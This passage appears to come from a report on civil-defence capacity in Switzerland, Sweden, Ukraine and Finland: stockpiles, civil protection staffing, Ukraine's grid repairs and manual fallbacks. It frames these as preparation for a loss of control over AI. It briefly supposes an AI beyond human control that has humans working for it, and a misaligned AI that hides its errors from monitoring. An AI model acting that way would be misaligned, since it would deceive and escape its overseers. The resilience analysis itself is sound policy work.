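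The value of the militia's rifles is harder to assess. Because soldiers keep them at home, a human occupier couldn't disarm the country by seizing a few depots. But rifles couldn't reach an AI system running in foreign data centers. They might still help people guard a food warehouse or retake a power station from humans working for the AI, though most soldiers would first need ammunition from the army. If nobody agreed on who was in charge, having weapons in so many homes could also make a breakdown more violent. All of this is inference, since Switzerland has never planned its militia for a loss of control over AI.

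### The people who do the repairs

Another part of the Swiss system, the civil protection service (*Zivilschutz*), is closer to what recovery would require. It consists mainly of men who are unfit for the army but fit enough for civil protection. According to BABS's *Civil protection organisation (CPO)* (2025), they prepare shelters, look after people who have lost their homes, provide logistics for the police and fire services, and clear and repair damage after floods, storms and avalanches. Repairs can go on for months, far longer than anyone is supposed to stay in a shelter.

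The civil defense service has too few people, however. Its target is 72,000, but on January 1, 2025 it had about 57,000. With some 4,500 recruits a year, it would shrink to around 50,000 by 2030, 30% below the target, according to BABS's *Verbesserung der Zivilschutzbestände* (2026).

The government has been trying to find more people for civil protection. According to Bluewin's *From 2026, all conscripts up to the age of 40* (2025), it raised the age limit for ordinary members from 36 to 40 from January 2026. This keeps trained people for longer. Under another reform, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, cantons with too many people will be able to transfer some to cantons with too few, as BABS's *BZG-Revision (Alimentierung Teil 1)* (2026) explains. If shortages remain, men in civilian service can be required to do part of that service in civil protection. The reform also covers some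 people who leave the army early, including those who finish basic training and then become unfit for service.

On November 30, 2025, about 84% of Swiss voters rejected a more radical solution, a popular initiative for a general citizens' service. It would have required all young citizens, women included, to serve in the army, in civil protection or in some other way that benefits society or the environment. Supporters wanted to share the duty equally and to prepare for other crises as well as war. The government replied that the army and civil protection did not need nearly so many people, and that taking them out of their jobs would cost too much.

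Only Swiss men have to serve. Women and foreign residents, who together make up well over half of the population, have no assigned task unless they volunteer. Sweden can call on residents of both sexes and any citizenship. In June 2026 the Federal Council proposed merging civil protection and civilian service into one disaster service. According to SRF's *Fusion Zivilschutz und -dienst*, the new service would still apply only to Swiss men and would require a constitutional change. If voters agree, it could start in 2031 or 2032.

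### Stocks in company warehouses

Switzerland has no coast and imports roughly half of its food, so it also needs stocks, most of which companies own. A firm that imports certain essential goods, or is the first to sell them, must sign a contract with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply and keep a minimum quantity beyond what its business needs. The industries run funds that compensate the firms, and customers pay for this through slightly higher prices.

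Switzerland's stockpile targets are about four and a half months' normal consumption for gasoline, diesel and heating oil, and three months for jet fuel. The targets for basic foods such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil are three to four months. Compulsory stocks of medicines, including antibiotics and strong painkillers, typically cover about three months. Finland's fuel stocks are similar, but its food grain would last more than twice as long.

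Companies rotate the compulsory stocks through their normal business, so the goods stay fresh and there are trucks, warehouses and staff to move them. This is cheaper than building a separate state reserve, but it makes the stocks depend on the companies' ordinary operations. If a firm's ordering software has failed, the firm may be unable to release its stock, whereas a shelter owner can still check the shelter in person.

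### Twenty-six ways of being ready

Switzerland leaves much of this work to its 26 cantons, which have their own governments and police forces, and to more than 2,000 municipalities. The federal government sets the legal framework, and the cantons organize civil protection to suit their terrain and hazards. The cantons and municipalities also plan which shelter each resident would use. They normally don't publish these plans, because people move and outdated versions would confuse residents.

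Under this arrangement, people in many parts of Switzerland have the authority and local knowledge to act. If the federal government in Bern lost communications, a canton could still assign shelters, send out its civil protection staff and open emergency meeting points, where people can get help and information when the phones are down. Capturing one central office would not give an AI system or a human opponent control of the rest. During the Cold War, Switzerland prepared for worse, with a secret resistance organization, P-26, and instructions to disbelieve any announcement of surrender.

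The protection people can count on varies by canton. Some cantons have ample shelter funds while others have spent theirs, and staff shortages vary too. The new *Bevölkerungs- und Zivilschutzgesetz* (BABS, 2025) requires cantons to report their staff shortages and surpluses every year, so the federal government can see where people are needed. The federal government is also connecting two staff databases so that it can assign men from civilian service to the cantons that need them. This should make readiness more even, but cantons with too few people will depend on a computer system they don't run.

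## What does Sweden's dismantled and rebuilt civil defense show?

Finland and Switzerland kept most of what they built during the Cold War. Sweden gave up much of its system and has been trying to rebuild it since 2015, so it is the best evidence among these countries of what happens when capacity lapses.

### A register of important companies

In the 1950s Sweden had the world's fourth-largest air force and large stocks of food, oil products and cash, as Hägglund writes in *Rebuilding Sweden’s crisis preparedness* (2020). The state printed ration cards in advance. Its stockpiling focused on about twenty critical foods and farm supplies, according to the consultancy Macklean.

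Stocks run out, so the state also planned to keep factories working in a war. Officials kept a register of "K-companies", the firms that would matter most in a crisis. Eriksson, Ottosson and Jansson (2025), in *K-företagen och det ekonomiska försvaret under perioden 1962–2002*, digitized the 1984 registers for four counties and found that they listed practically every firm that could have qualified. Each firm had a form listing a contact person, the goods the firm should make, and the materials, power, machines and staff it would need. Officials had to visit each firm at least every three years.

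The three historians regard 1984 as the high point of this planning, but they found that it worked much worse than one would think from the register. The responsible agency repeatedly admitted that many firms had no current agreement with the state or took no regular part in planning. It is easy to find forms in the archives from the mid-1960s that nobody seems to have updated before officials cancelled them in the 1990s. By then the contact person had probably retired, and the factory may have been making something else. The system would have needed fairly long warning of a war to work as intended.

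### What Sweden gave up

The dismantling took at least 15 years. Parliament made the first large cuts in 1987, when it reduced the support given to textile firms on defense grounds. The Local dates the dismantling of total defense as a whole to 1995 onward. Stockpiles of farm supplies were practically empty by 1997, and food stockpiles a couple of years later. In 2002 parliament closed down the economic part of total defense, including the K-companies.

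According to Hägglund, the state sold, donated or destroyed its stockpiles. It burned 7.3 million protective masks and cut the number of field hospitals from around fifty to two. It also sold, demolished or sealed off buildings. The armed forces did much the same. Riksdagens revisorer, parliament's auditors at the time, reported that after a defense decision in 2000 the armed forces expected more than half of their supplies to become surplus. Sweden also stopped building shelters, let civil conscription (compulsory service in civilian wartime jobs) lapse and made military service voluntary in 2010.

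The government made these changes because it judged an armed attack unlikely within the next ten years and wanted forces for missions abroad instead. It expected trade within the EU to reduce the need for national stocks, and companies were moving to just-in-time deliveries, which avoid large warehouses. Planning for accidents and natural disasters continued, but the government thought regional and local bodies could do most of it.

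Some capacity disappeared without anyone deciding to get rid of it. Until 2009, the state-owned company Apoteket AB had a monopoly on pharmacies and was responsible for supplying medicine in crises and war. When Sweden ended the monopoly, it did not give this responsibility to anyone else. Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, describes the government's response in *Den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad* (2025). Health officials had warned about weaknesses in the medicine supply since 2007. An inquiry set up in 2011 proposed solutions, but the government did not act on them. Another inquiry proposed special emergency pharmacies in 2021. In December 2023, the agency asked to design them recommended, among other things, further study. The health ministry told the auditors that it had taken other measures in the meantime.

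The lost stocks could have helped Sweden during the coronavirus pandemic. In spring 2020 the country ran short of medical equipment. Each of its 21 regions bought and stored supplies in its own way, and no one coordinated them nationally. France and Germany then stopped exporting certain goods that hospitals needed, so the assumption about EU trade failed when Sweden relied on it. The burned masks were meant for war and may not have suited a hospital ward, but a working national stockpile like Finland's would at least have given Sweden some initial supplies.

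### Money, stocks and new agencies

Civil defense had no dedicated funding for the first few years after planning resumed in 2015. It received about SEK 0.4 billion a year from 2018 to 2020. Funding rose to 1.4 billion in 2021, 2.7 billion in 2022, 3.8 billion in 2023 and 5.9 billion in 2024. The government plans to spend 19.4 billion in 2028, seven times as much as in 2022, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New package for stronger civil defence*.

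Parliament adopted a new total defense resolution for 2025–2030 in December 2024. It gives civil defense SEK 37.5 billion (about $3.4 billion), as the Government Offices of Sweden's *Defence Resolution 2025-2030* confirms. Some accounts incorrectly say 35.7 billion. The money must be on top of earlier budgets, since planned civil defense spending for 2028 alone is more than half of the 37.5 billion. Military defense gets an extra SEK 170 billion over the same period, about 4.5 times as much.

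In 2025 all eight parties in parliament agreed to speed up the rebuilding of civil defense. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Agreement on defence* also defines civil defense as measures for a heightened state of alert and war that go beyond what an organization should already be doing, including for peacetime crises. An agency that wanted to use civil defense money to prepare for a loss of control over AI would therefore probably have to argue that the same measure would help in a war. That would be easy for a diesel generator or a store of grain, but harder for a team that practices shutting down data centers.

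The latest package, for 2026–2028, adds about SEK 12 billion, together with some money the government had set aside earlier. Health and social care get 4.9 billion, partly for medical stocks. Municipalities and regions get 4.6 billion, partly to help with the meals they serve in schools and care homes. Another 2.1 billion goes to food and drinking water, mostly for emergency stockpiles.

Under the Swedish government's draft law, *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan* (2026), the state would own emergency food-chain stocks, but companies would hold most of them within their normal business, as in Switzerland. Sweden would not return to the huge state stores of the Cold War. Grain and farm supplies come first. The law would cover anything in the food chain, from seed and fertilizer to spare parts for machines, and also food that matters for morale. The Swedish Food Agency suggested coffee, tea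 and canned meat. The government could release the stocks in a war, or when another extraordinary event causes a food shortage. That wording would presumably cover a shortage caused by AI.

Sweden also has its first national strategy for supply preparedness. According to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, the strategy's goals are to keep supplies moving, make up for market disruptions, and decide who gets supplies first when there isn't enough. It lists 19 priority measures, including better stockpiling and more cooperation with other Nordic countries.

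The organization of civil defense has also changed. Since October 2022, about 60 state agencies have had special responsibilities for preparedness, and Sweden has grouped its 21 counties into six civil defense regions. Each sector, such as energy or food, has one coordinating agency. Also in 2022, a single minister took over civil defense from the justice ministry. The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency became the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency in 2026.

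Civil conscription has returned too. The government wants to enroll and train people for municipal rescue services and to develop civilian service for those who already know how to repair the power grid. In September 2026 it extended conscription and told county administrations to improve their ability to get shelters ready quickly (Regeringskansliet, *Civilplikten utökas och förmågan att snabbt ställa i ordning skyddsrum stärks*, 2026). More rules on staffing followed in November (Regeringskansliet, *Nya regler som stärker personalförsörjningen i det civila försvaret*, 2026).

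### What is still missing

Riksrevisionen concluded in February 2025 that Sweden's total defense capability was still "far too low" more than nine years after the decision to resume planning. It found that work on the civil side had only begun in earnest in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The auditors blame much of this on vague instructions. Every agency has to take "the requirements of total defense" into account in its work, but the auditors found no precise explanation of what this means. The only example one government inquiry gave was that new housing next to a firing range could restrict shooting because of the noise. For most of the period, civilian agencies also didn't know what help the armed forces would need from them. The armed forces made this clear enough only in 2023 and 2024.

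Money was the other problem. Before the 2020 defense decision, agencies estimated that they needed SEK 9.7 billion. The government settled on 4.2 billion, the amount a cross-party defense commission had proposed in 2017. It did so even though its officials had material suggesting that basic infrastructure alone needed another 55 to 60 billion a year. The auditors concluded that agencies did little until they received money earmarked for civil defense.

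Once the government became worried, it overcorrected, demanding so much reporting that agencies had less time to build anything. The auditors counted just over 600 civil defense assignments in agencies' annual instructions, although an assignment sent to 27 agencies counted as 27. There were also about 40 official inquiries.

The audit stops at the end of 2024, before most of the new money arrived, so Sweden may be doing better now. But more money will not close every gap. The civil defense agency described what Sweden could achieve with SEK 10, 15 or 20 billion a year, and its director general said that some shortcomings would remain even at 20 billion, as Nordic Defence Sector reported. Planned spending for 2028 is just below that level. In October 2026 the government was still asking parliament to settle the basic duties of local authorities (Regeringskansliet, *Kommuners och regioners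 grundläggande beredskap inför kris och krig*, 2026).

### How long each part takes to restore

Stocks should be the quickest to restore, since a government can buy grain as soon as it has the money and somewhere to store it. In Sweden, most of the delay came before any buying. The civil contingencies agency said in 2014 that the country needed a solution for emergency supplies, but none was in place ten years later. Under the 2026 draft law, food stocks are still expected to grow gradually over a long period. Finland enlarged its grain stockpile in less than three and a half years because it already had an agency, warehouses and registered suppliers.

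Organizations took longer to rebuild. Sweden needed seven years, from 2015 to 2022, just to decide which agency was responsible for what. In several sectors, officials began regular talks with companies only toward the end of the period the auditors studied.

Trained people take the longest to replace. Sweden brought back military conscription in 2017, seven years after ending it, but on a small scale. It trained about 7,000 conscripts in 2023 and wants to train 10,000 a year by 2030 and 12,000 by 2035. An earlier plan aimed for 14,000 (Szymański and Tarociński, 2024, *Sweden*). The wartime forces should grow from 88,000 members when the resolution passed to 130,000 by 2035. Growth is slow partly because Sweden first needs more officers to train conscripts and another center to test recruits. Rebuilding after the seven-year gap will therefore take at least eighteen years, from 2017 to 2035.

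Shelters are the exception. Sweden still has those from the Cold War because concrete lasts for decades even when neglected. Their doors and filters need work, and the government is paying to renovate them faster. It doesn't plan to build new ones for civilians because of the cost, but it will make it possible for local authorities and citizens to build them.

These periods come from a single country, and some of the delay was a political choice. A frightened government with plenty of money could move faster. The order is still plausible for other countries, because a government can buy grain on the world market but can't buy experienced instructors or officials who have worked with the same companies for ten years.

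### Why the loss is hard to notice

A warehouse full of masks costs rent every year and brings no benefit in a year without a crisis. A finance ministry can see exactly what the rent is, so closing the warehouse looks like a free saving. The minister who closes it will probably have left office by the time anyone needs a mask. Every country will then need masks at once, including the countries that make them, so masks may be hard to import.

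Capacity can also decay without any cuts. The K-companies stayed on the register for decades while their forms went out of date, and no ordinary event exposed this because Sweden was at peace. Sweden could have found out only by calling the firms and asking them to do what their forms said. Exercises provide this kind of test, and so does using the reserve in everyday life, as Swiss companies do with their compulsory stocks.

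The same thing could happen to the skills people would need after losing control over AI. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order its drugs, but staff still spend two days a year practicing with paper forms. If the system works well for five years, the practice costs money each year and makes no difference to any patient. A sensible manager would be tempted to drop it, and nothing would go wrong until the system failed. To relearn how to use the paper forms, the hospital would then need somebody who remembered. No one has studied Sweden's experience for this purpose, so the comparison is an inference, but the incentives look much the same.

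Apoteket's lost duty is perhaps the closer parallel. An organization that automates a job may not realize that its staff were also a fallback. When they leave, the organization loses that fallback without any minister or manager having decided to abolish it.

### Were the cuts reasonable?

There is a good case for the cuts. The forecast behind them was right, since nobody attacked Sweden in the following ten years, or has since. Sweden would have paid for readiness that it never used in a war. The money could have done more good elsewhere, such as in ordinary hospitals, which also make a country more resilient.

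The old system was also worse than it looks in retrospect. As Eriksson and colleagues show, part of its budget went to declining industries. The 1977 defense decision gave textile firms support that had little to do with wartime needs, and Sweden couldn't afford to keep this up for more than a few years. Even if Sweden had kept everything, it would have had to redo much of the work by now. A plan from 1984, for example, does not cover mobile networks or cloud computing.

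These arguments justify a smaller and more modern system, but not the near absence of one. A forecast of ten years without an attack makes it safe to dismantle only what a country can rebuild in less than ten years. Under its own plans, Sweden will need about twenty years, from 2015 to 2035. Sweden also made poor use of the warning it got when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Swedish civil defense had no earmarked budget for half of the eight years between then and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

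Sweden would probably have done better to sell most of the goods and keep the means of replacing them. That would have required a small agency with up-to-date lists of companies, some instructors, a few working stockpiles and a law stating who supplies medicine in a crisis. Finland's supply agency has only about a hundred employees. Sweden's civil contingencies agency, which had a much broader range of tasks, had about 1,000 in 2020, so a lack of officials was not the main obstacle. But Finland's long border with Russia made it easier to persuade voters there that the expense was worthwhile.

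With AI, a government may have less time than Sweden had. The abilities of AI systems have changed a great deal within a single year, while Sweden's new civil defense structure took seven years to set up. There may also be no clear event, like the annexation of Crimea, that convinces all parties the danger is real. If so, people would have to recover with whatever stocks, organizations and skills they had on the day they lost control.

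## What has the war in Ukraine shown?

Finland, Sweden and Switzerland have tested most of their preparations only in exercises. Ukrainians have had to rely on theirs under attack since February 2022, although they had much less in place. Their enemy is human and mainly uses missiles and drones, so any lessons about AI are inferences. Ukraine's experience is still the best evidence of how a modern society copes when an attacker keeps breaking the systems it depends on.

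### Volunteers in the first weeks

Ukraine's parliament passed a law on national resistance in July 2021. It took effect on January 1, 2022, less than eight weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion. The law covers territorial defense, a resistance movement for occupied areas, and training to prepare ordinary citizens for war.

The law made the Territorial Defense Forces a separate branch of the military. About 10,000 professionals would staff it in peacetime, and local reservists would bring it to around 130,000 in a war. Each region would have its own brigade. Municipalities could add unpaid volunteer units, whose members could bring their own hunting rifles and took orders from the local battalion commander.

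When the invasion began, the brigades had commanders and a structure but few reservists, because recruitment had just started. Volunteers filled them almost at once. Oleksii Reznikov, then the defense minister, said in early March that nearly 100,000 people had joined. In Kyiv, officials handed out about 18,000 assault rifles in the first two days. Some recruits had fought in eastern Ukraine after 2014, and others had never fired a gun. Most units had almost no armored vehicles or artillery, and many volunteers had to find their own body armor.

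The volunteers mostly ran checkpoints, guarded bridges and public buildings, and looked for saboteurs, which freed regular soldiers to fight. In the southern town of Voznesensk, residents blocked streets, soldiers blew up a bridge, and volunteers also used their phones to tell artillery crews where the Russian vehicles were. The Russians retreated. In Kherson, a group of territorial defenders with rifles and gasoline bombs tried to stop armored vehicles in a park, and the Russians killed many of them.

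The regular army was mainly responsible for stopping the invasion. Zabrodskyi, Watling, Danylyuk and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, conclude that massed fire from two artillery brigades blunted the attack on Kyiv. Volunteers made it harder for Russian troops to move unseen, but they could not have replaced those brigades.

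Ukraine's territorial units were supposed to protect their members' own towns. In May 2022, within three months of the full-scale invasion, parliament let commanders send them outside their home regions, and many then reinforced the army in the east as ordinary infantry.

### Mayors and charities

Local government was better prepared than the territorial defense. From 2014 Ukraine merged more than 10,000 local councils into about 1,470 larger municipalities and gave them a large share of the income tax. *The Source of Ukraine's Resilience* (Brik and Murtazashvili, 2022) argues that this reform gave mayors the money, staff and authority to act when the invasion came. In the first weeks mayors arranged evacuations, bread deliveries and shelter, often before officials in Kyiv could give them instructions.

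The Russians evidently thought the mayors mattered. In March 2022 they abducted Ivan Fedorov, the mayor of Melitopol, and replaced him with a more compliant politician. Residents protested, and within days Ukraine got Fedorov back in a prisoner exchange. Because towns could run themselves, the occupiers had to take control of each one separately.

But local control doesn't guarantee good results. For *'Kyiv is not ready for this'*, Doluda (2026) spoke to people in the capital who complained that the city had too few shelters and had not finished repairs from earlier strikes.

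Charities and informal groups supplied much of what the state couldn't. The best known, Come Back Alive, dates from 2014, when the army was short of almost everything. After the 2022 invasion, some groups bought vehicles, drones, radios and first aid kits and drove them to the front. Others delivered food and medicine to people who could not leave home. They did not need a ministry's permission, but they relied on banking apps and social media to collect most of their money.

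### Repairing the grid while Russia attacks it

Russia has repeatedly tried to bring down Ukraine's electricity system since the fall of 2022. Before 2022, Ukraine had roughly 38 gigawatts of dispatchable capacity, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Dispatchable plants, unlike wind and solar, can raise their output when people need more power. After heavy attacks in the spring of 2024, Russia had occupied, damaged or destroyed about two thirds of this capacity.

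Crews repaired much of the damage, but Russia attacked again. In the winter of 2025–2026 it damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than half of what had been available that fall, according to OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026). The research group Green Deal Ukraina estimates that conventional plants could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts at times, while demand on cold days peaked at about 18. That left a gap of at least 6 gigawatts. Imports could cover at most 2.45 gigawatts, and the rest had to come from generators or go unmet.

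Some outages lasted more than 24 hours. On several occasions around 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment buildings lost heating for days, which affected about 2 million people. In early February Russia destroyed the Darnytska heating and power plant, which had supplied 1,100 buildings. Temperatures in many homes fell to 12°C. Workers had to drain the pipes of unheated buildings to keep them from freezing, and old pipes often burst when hot water returned. On January 31, without a further attack, one failure set off others across seven regions and in Moldova.

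The grid as a whole kept working because crews repaired it faster than they could have built anything new. OSW writes that crews can usually fix drone damage in a few hours to half a day. By March 2026 they had partially restored 3.5 of the 9 gigawatts lost, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). In the same period Ukraine connected about 0.9 gigawatts of small, scattered generation, which is harder to destroy but replaced only a tenth of the loss.

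Repairs require parts as well as skill. Large transformers are the hardest to replace because manufacturers can take a year or more to deliver one. Ukraine therefore keeps spares and collects used equipment from abroad. The ministry runs warehouses for these parts, and reported receiving 114 shipments (about 1,700 tonnes) from foreign partners and sending 405 (about 3,300 tonnes) to energy companies. If both figures cover the same months, roughly half of what the companies received, by weight, was already in the warehouses.

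Russia has also adapted. Ukraine's energy minister says Russia now targets repair crews, according to *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026). In November 2026, Russian strikes damaged ten facilities of one power company around Kyiv in a single week, and repairs took four days. Only a third of the country's transformers had protective structures, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026).

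The coming winter could be worse than the last. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) found that by September 2026 Ukraine had completed only 47% of its regional resilience plans, which are meant to protect heat, water and sewage as well as electricity. In November, experts told NV that Russia had destroyed all the power generation inside Kyiv (*Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power, subway runs, and water*, 2026). On December 4 the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions.

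### Generators and heated rooms

People have coped with power shortages mostly by using generators. In January 2026 the government set aside 2.56 billion hryvnias, about $58 million, to buy generators for local communities, and another 800 million for backup power in apartment buildings. *Ukraine's Energy Sector in January 2026* (Riabtsev, 2026) contrasts generators with rooftop solar panels, which are largely useless in winter.

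The generators need fuel, but Ukraine can't build up large reserves as Finland does. Its only working refinery most likely stopped for good in 2025, and Russia keeps destroying fuel depots, so Ukraine depends on a steady flow of imports from many suppliers. Imports reached nearly a million tonnes a month in December and January, probably because so many generators were running. A steady flow is harder to bomb than a depot, but it would stop if the neighboring countries' refineries, borders or payment systems shut down. Finland could still use its stocks in that case, until they ran out.

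The government opened thousands of "Points of Invincibility" from November 2022 for people with no heat or power at home. These are tents or rooms in schools, fire stations and other public buildings, with heating, water, sockets and internet access. They are a good example of a fallback because a generator that could supply only a few apartments can let hundreds of people charge their phones, warm up and get news.

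But a heated room nearby doesn't help someone who can't get out of their apartment. Doluda describes a man who sat in a car for more than four hours with his 86-year-old mother, who had a broken foot, because the elevator to her 13th-floor apartment had no power. Harasym (2026), in *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, analyzed answers from 170 Kyiv residents and found that power, water and heating often failed at different times. Power might come back briefly and then go off again for 12 hours or more, which made it hard even to plan a meal. The 170 were readers who chose to respond, so they may have had worse experiences than most.

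Russia has also targeted food. In the fall of 2026 it began hitting warehouses and supermarket distribution centers, and some products disappeared from shops in Kyiv. One mother of two told Doluda that she had filled her balcony with rice, canned vegetables and water. Households like hers now keep more than the three days' supply that Finland recommends, but panic buying empties the shelves for everyone else.

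### The night the breakers opened

Ukraine has also faced an attack much closer to what an uncontrolled AI might do. On December 23, 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies, the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reconstructs the attack, which the US government later attributed to Russian military intelligence.

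The hackers had started months earlier by emailing employees infected Office documents. When employees opened the documents and enabled macros, malware called BlackEnergy gave the hackers access to the companies' office networks. The hackers explored these networks, stole passwords, and used them to log in to the separate networks that control the grid, as an employee working from home would.

Around 3:30 in the afternoon, the attackers took over the dispatchers' computers and began to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect power lines. At one company, a dispatcher watched the cursor move across the screen and click on one breaker after another, but could not regain control of the computer. Another of the three companies lost 30 substations.

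The hackers also did what they could to slow the recovery:

- They overwrote the software in devices that pass commands to the substations, so dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely.
- They switched off backup power supplies at control centers.
- They flooded a call center with fake calls, so customers could not report outages.
- They ran a program that wiped computers.

People could still close breakers by hand, so the companies sent crews to the substations and restored power everywhere within about six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair, and the companies ran parts of the network manually for months.

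A year later hackers cut power to part of Kyiv by attacking a single transmission substation. This time the malware could send commands to the breakers without a person directing it. Staff again switched to manual control and restored power in a little over an hour.

Both recoveries depended on favorable circumstances. Automation was fairly recent, the equipment still had manual controls, and the companies still employed enough people who knew how to use them. Crews had working vehicles, fuel and phones, and most of the country still had power. The hackers left the breakers and transformers intact, so repairs took hours, compared with four days around Kyiv in November 2026. A more capable attacker could try to destroy equipment by operating it wrongly, or send crews false instructions.

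Even so, these attacks are the clearest case in which independent capacity defeated an opponent inside a country's computers. The companies did not have to find the hackers or remove them from the network before restoring power. If the same is true of a loss of control over AI, some recovery could begin before anyone has contained the AI.

### Why Ukraine also moved online

In most other respects, Ukrainians responded to the war by using more computers. Ukrainian rules required government data to stay in the country until parliament changed them about a week before the invasion. Officials then copied registers and other important data to data centers abroad, sending some over the internet and loading some onto portable storage devices that Amazon had shipped in. *Defending Ukraine* (Microsoft, 2022) reports that Russia aimed one of its first missile strikes at a government data center, but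 by then the center no longer held the only copies of its data.

Satellite internet became just as important. On the morning of the invasion, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat, a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The first terminals for Starlink, a network owned by the American company SpaceX, arrived within days, and tens of thousands followed. Soldiers use them to fly drones and direct artillery. Hospitals, town halls and Points of Invincibility use them when other connections fail.

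Other examples are part of daily life. People have been able to apply for aid and report damage to their homes through the government's app, Diia. Since 2024, men of military age have used another app, Reserve+, to update the details the army needs to call them up. Commanders follow the fighting on a shared digital map called Delta. According to РБК-Україна's *Тривог менше на 42%, а реакція*, a local situation center in Kharkiv, near the Russian border, has cut the number of air-raid alerts by 42%, which spares people many pointless trips to a shelter.

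Much of this technology helped because it was outside Russia's reach, but it did not make Ukraine independent. In July 2025 a Starlink failure cut connections along the whole front for about two and a half hours. SpaceX can also decide where the service works, and Ukraine can't overrule it. One inference is that backups kept abroad, safe from missiles, may be unsafe in a different emergency. If governments had to shut down large data centers to contain an uncontrolled AI, Ukraine could lose access to its foreign copies when it most needed them.

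Cyberattacks have exposed this dependence within Ukraine. In December 2023 hackers disabled Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, for several days. About 24 million customers lost service, and some air-raid sirens stopped working. A year later another attack took down the justice ministry's registers for weeks, and registry offices recorded births and deaths on paper. When hackers disabled the railway's online ticketing for nearly four days in March 2025, passengers lined up at ticket counters and the trains kept running.

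The railway and the registry offices could fall back on the old procedures because their staff still knew them and had somewhere to carry them out. Kyivstar's customers had no slower alternative to phone calls, and could only buy a SIM card from another operator or find Wi-Fi. Some networks also posed a more direct danger in 2022, when hackers used a Ukrainian news site to spread a faked video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender.

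### What was ready and what people made up

Many of Ukraine's wartime improvisations had years of work behind them. The army had been fighting in the east since 2014 and had reformed itself during that time, so hundreds of thousands of veterans already knew what to do. Mayors already had their own budgets. Electricity engineers had spent years preparing to connect to the European grid. By coincidence, they disconnected from Russia's grid for a planned test hours before the invasion, and they joined Europe's three weeks later. Last winter, imports over those connections provided about 20% of Ukraine's electricity.

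Before the invasion, the territorial defense was partly ready, with a law and commanders but few people. The move to foreign clouds was also partly prepared, since officials had changed the rules but not yet moved most of the data. Starlink, the Points of Invincibility, the new fuel routes and most of the generators came after the invasion.

Several of the improvised measures depended on satellite terminals, cloud storage, transformers, electricity and money from countries that were not under attack. This help came with conditions. In early 2026 Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop supplying Ukraine with electricity, though neither did. Hungary supplied nearly half of Ukraine's imported electricity that February.

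A loss of control over AI could hit everyone who might otherwise help at the same time, so Ukraine's experience makes a weaker case for relying on improvisation after an AI disaster than in a war between two countries. The strengths Ukrainians had built themselves would still be useful, such as capable mayors, people who could repair things and a habit of organizing without waiting for orders.

### What Finland has learned from Ukraine

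Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency followed the war for four and a half years and took officials and company representatives to Ukraine before publishing its lessons on October 27, 2026. The agency is best known for its warehouses, but its main conclusion is that stockpiles, backup systems and protection for individual functions are not enough in a crisis that lasts for years, and that society also has to keep ordinary life, business and public services going.

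The agency's first lesson concerns staff, since society can't work without people to run it. The agency also recommends spreading important functions over many small units, repairing damage quickly, managing dependence on energy, telecommunications and transport, sharing information, and working closely with companies. Suomenmaa's *Raportti* (2026) adds that the agency advises against directing a crisis entirely from the capital. Finland's competent authority principle is already consistent with this advice, although a national agency controls the country's stockpiles, whose locations are secret.

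These lessons concern a military threat, and not all of them would help against AI. For example, the agency mentions sharing information through mobile apps that tell people when to take shelter, but such an app would be of little use if people could no longer trust their phones. The public version also leaves out Finland's own weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell how far the country falls short.

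Research by Finland's health institute, THL, supports the agency's emphasis on daily life. THL reviewed 288 publications and interviewed 34 experts on how the war has affected Ukrainian civilians. It found that people coped better when services continued and they could keep up their normal routines, according to Demokraatti's *THL* (2026). They were still exhausted, worried about money and under enormous strain.

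On December 1, 2026, the supply agency followed up with a report on social services, which it says have prepared less well for a long war than health care has. Teige (2026), in *Who Keeps Care Going After an Evacuation?*, points out that a town that takes in evacuees has to know who is coming and who needs daily nursing, money or housing. If the national registers were down or nobody trusted them, someone would have to question the evacuees and write down their answers as each bus arrived.

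## How far does this capacity depend on computers and AI?

Writing down evacuees' answers as they get off a bus takes only paper, pens and people who know what to ask, but most of total defense needs more. Finland's stored grain would be of little use if the only list of warehouses were on a server that nobody could reach. Topi Manner, who chairs the National Emergency Supply Council, writes in the National Emergency Supply Agency's annual review that virtually all activities, including energy, health care, defense and logistics, increasingly rely on telecommunications networks, automation and data platforms.

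### When does a fallback count?

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes counting a manual fallback for an AI system only if it has staff who can still do the job without the AI and who practice often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the organization has closed down the old process or let it decay.

Shelby also sorts AI systems by how easily an organization could manage without them. A system is *substitutable* if another model or supplier could replace it, and *degradable* if people or a simpler program could do the work, but more slowly. It is *irreducible* if the service stops when the AI does. For example, an AI assistant that answers a bank's customers is degradable as long as the bank keeps a call center big enough to take all the calls. If the bank cuts the call center, the assistant becomes harder to do without, even though the AI hasn't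 changed.

Shelby wrote this test for British financial firms, so applying it to total defense is an inference. Shelby also has no figures on how many fallbacks would pass. The test fits the cases in the earlier sections. The Ukrainian power companies that restored electricity by hand in 2015 would have passed, while many of Sweden's K-companies would have failed because they had a form but no current agreement or regular practice.

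Shelby also points out that AI systems often fail without stopping. A model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, and monitoring that only checks whether it responds will miss this. People usually start fallback plans when something breaks. If an AI system that orders drugs for hospitals began ordering slightly too little of everything, nobody would switch to the paper forms until patients ran short. Shelby therefore advises firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. Even that may not be enough with a misaligned AI, which might hide its errors.

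### Seven parts of the system

The table applies the test to seven things that people would need in most emergencies.

| Part | What it needs | Fallback | Has anyone exercised the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
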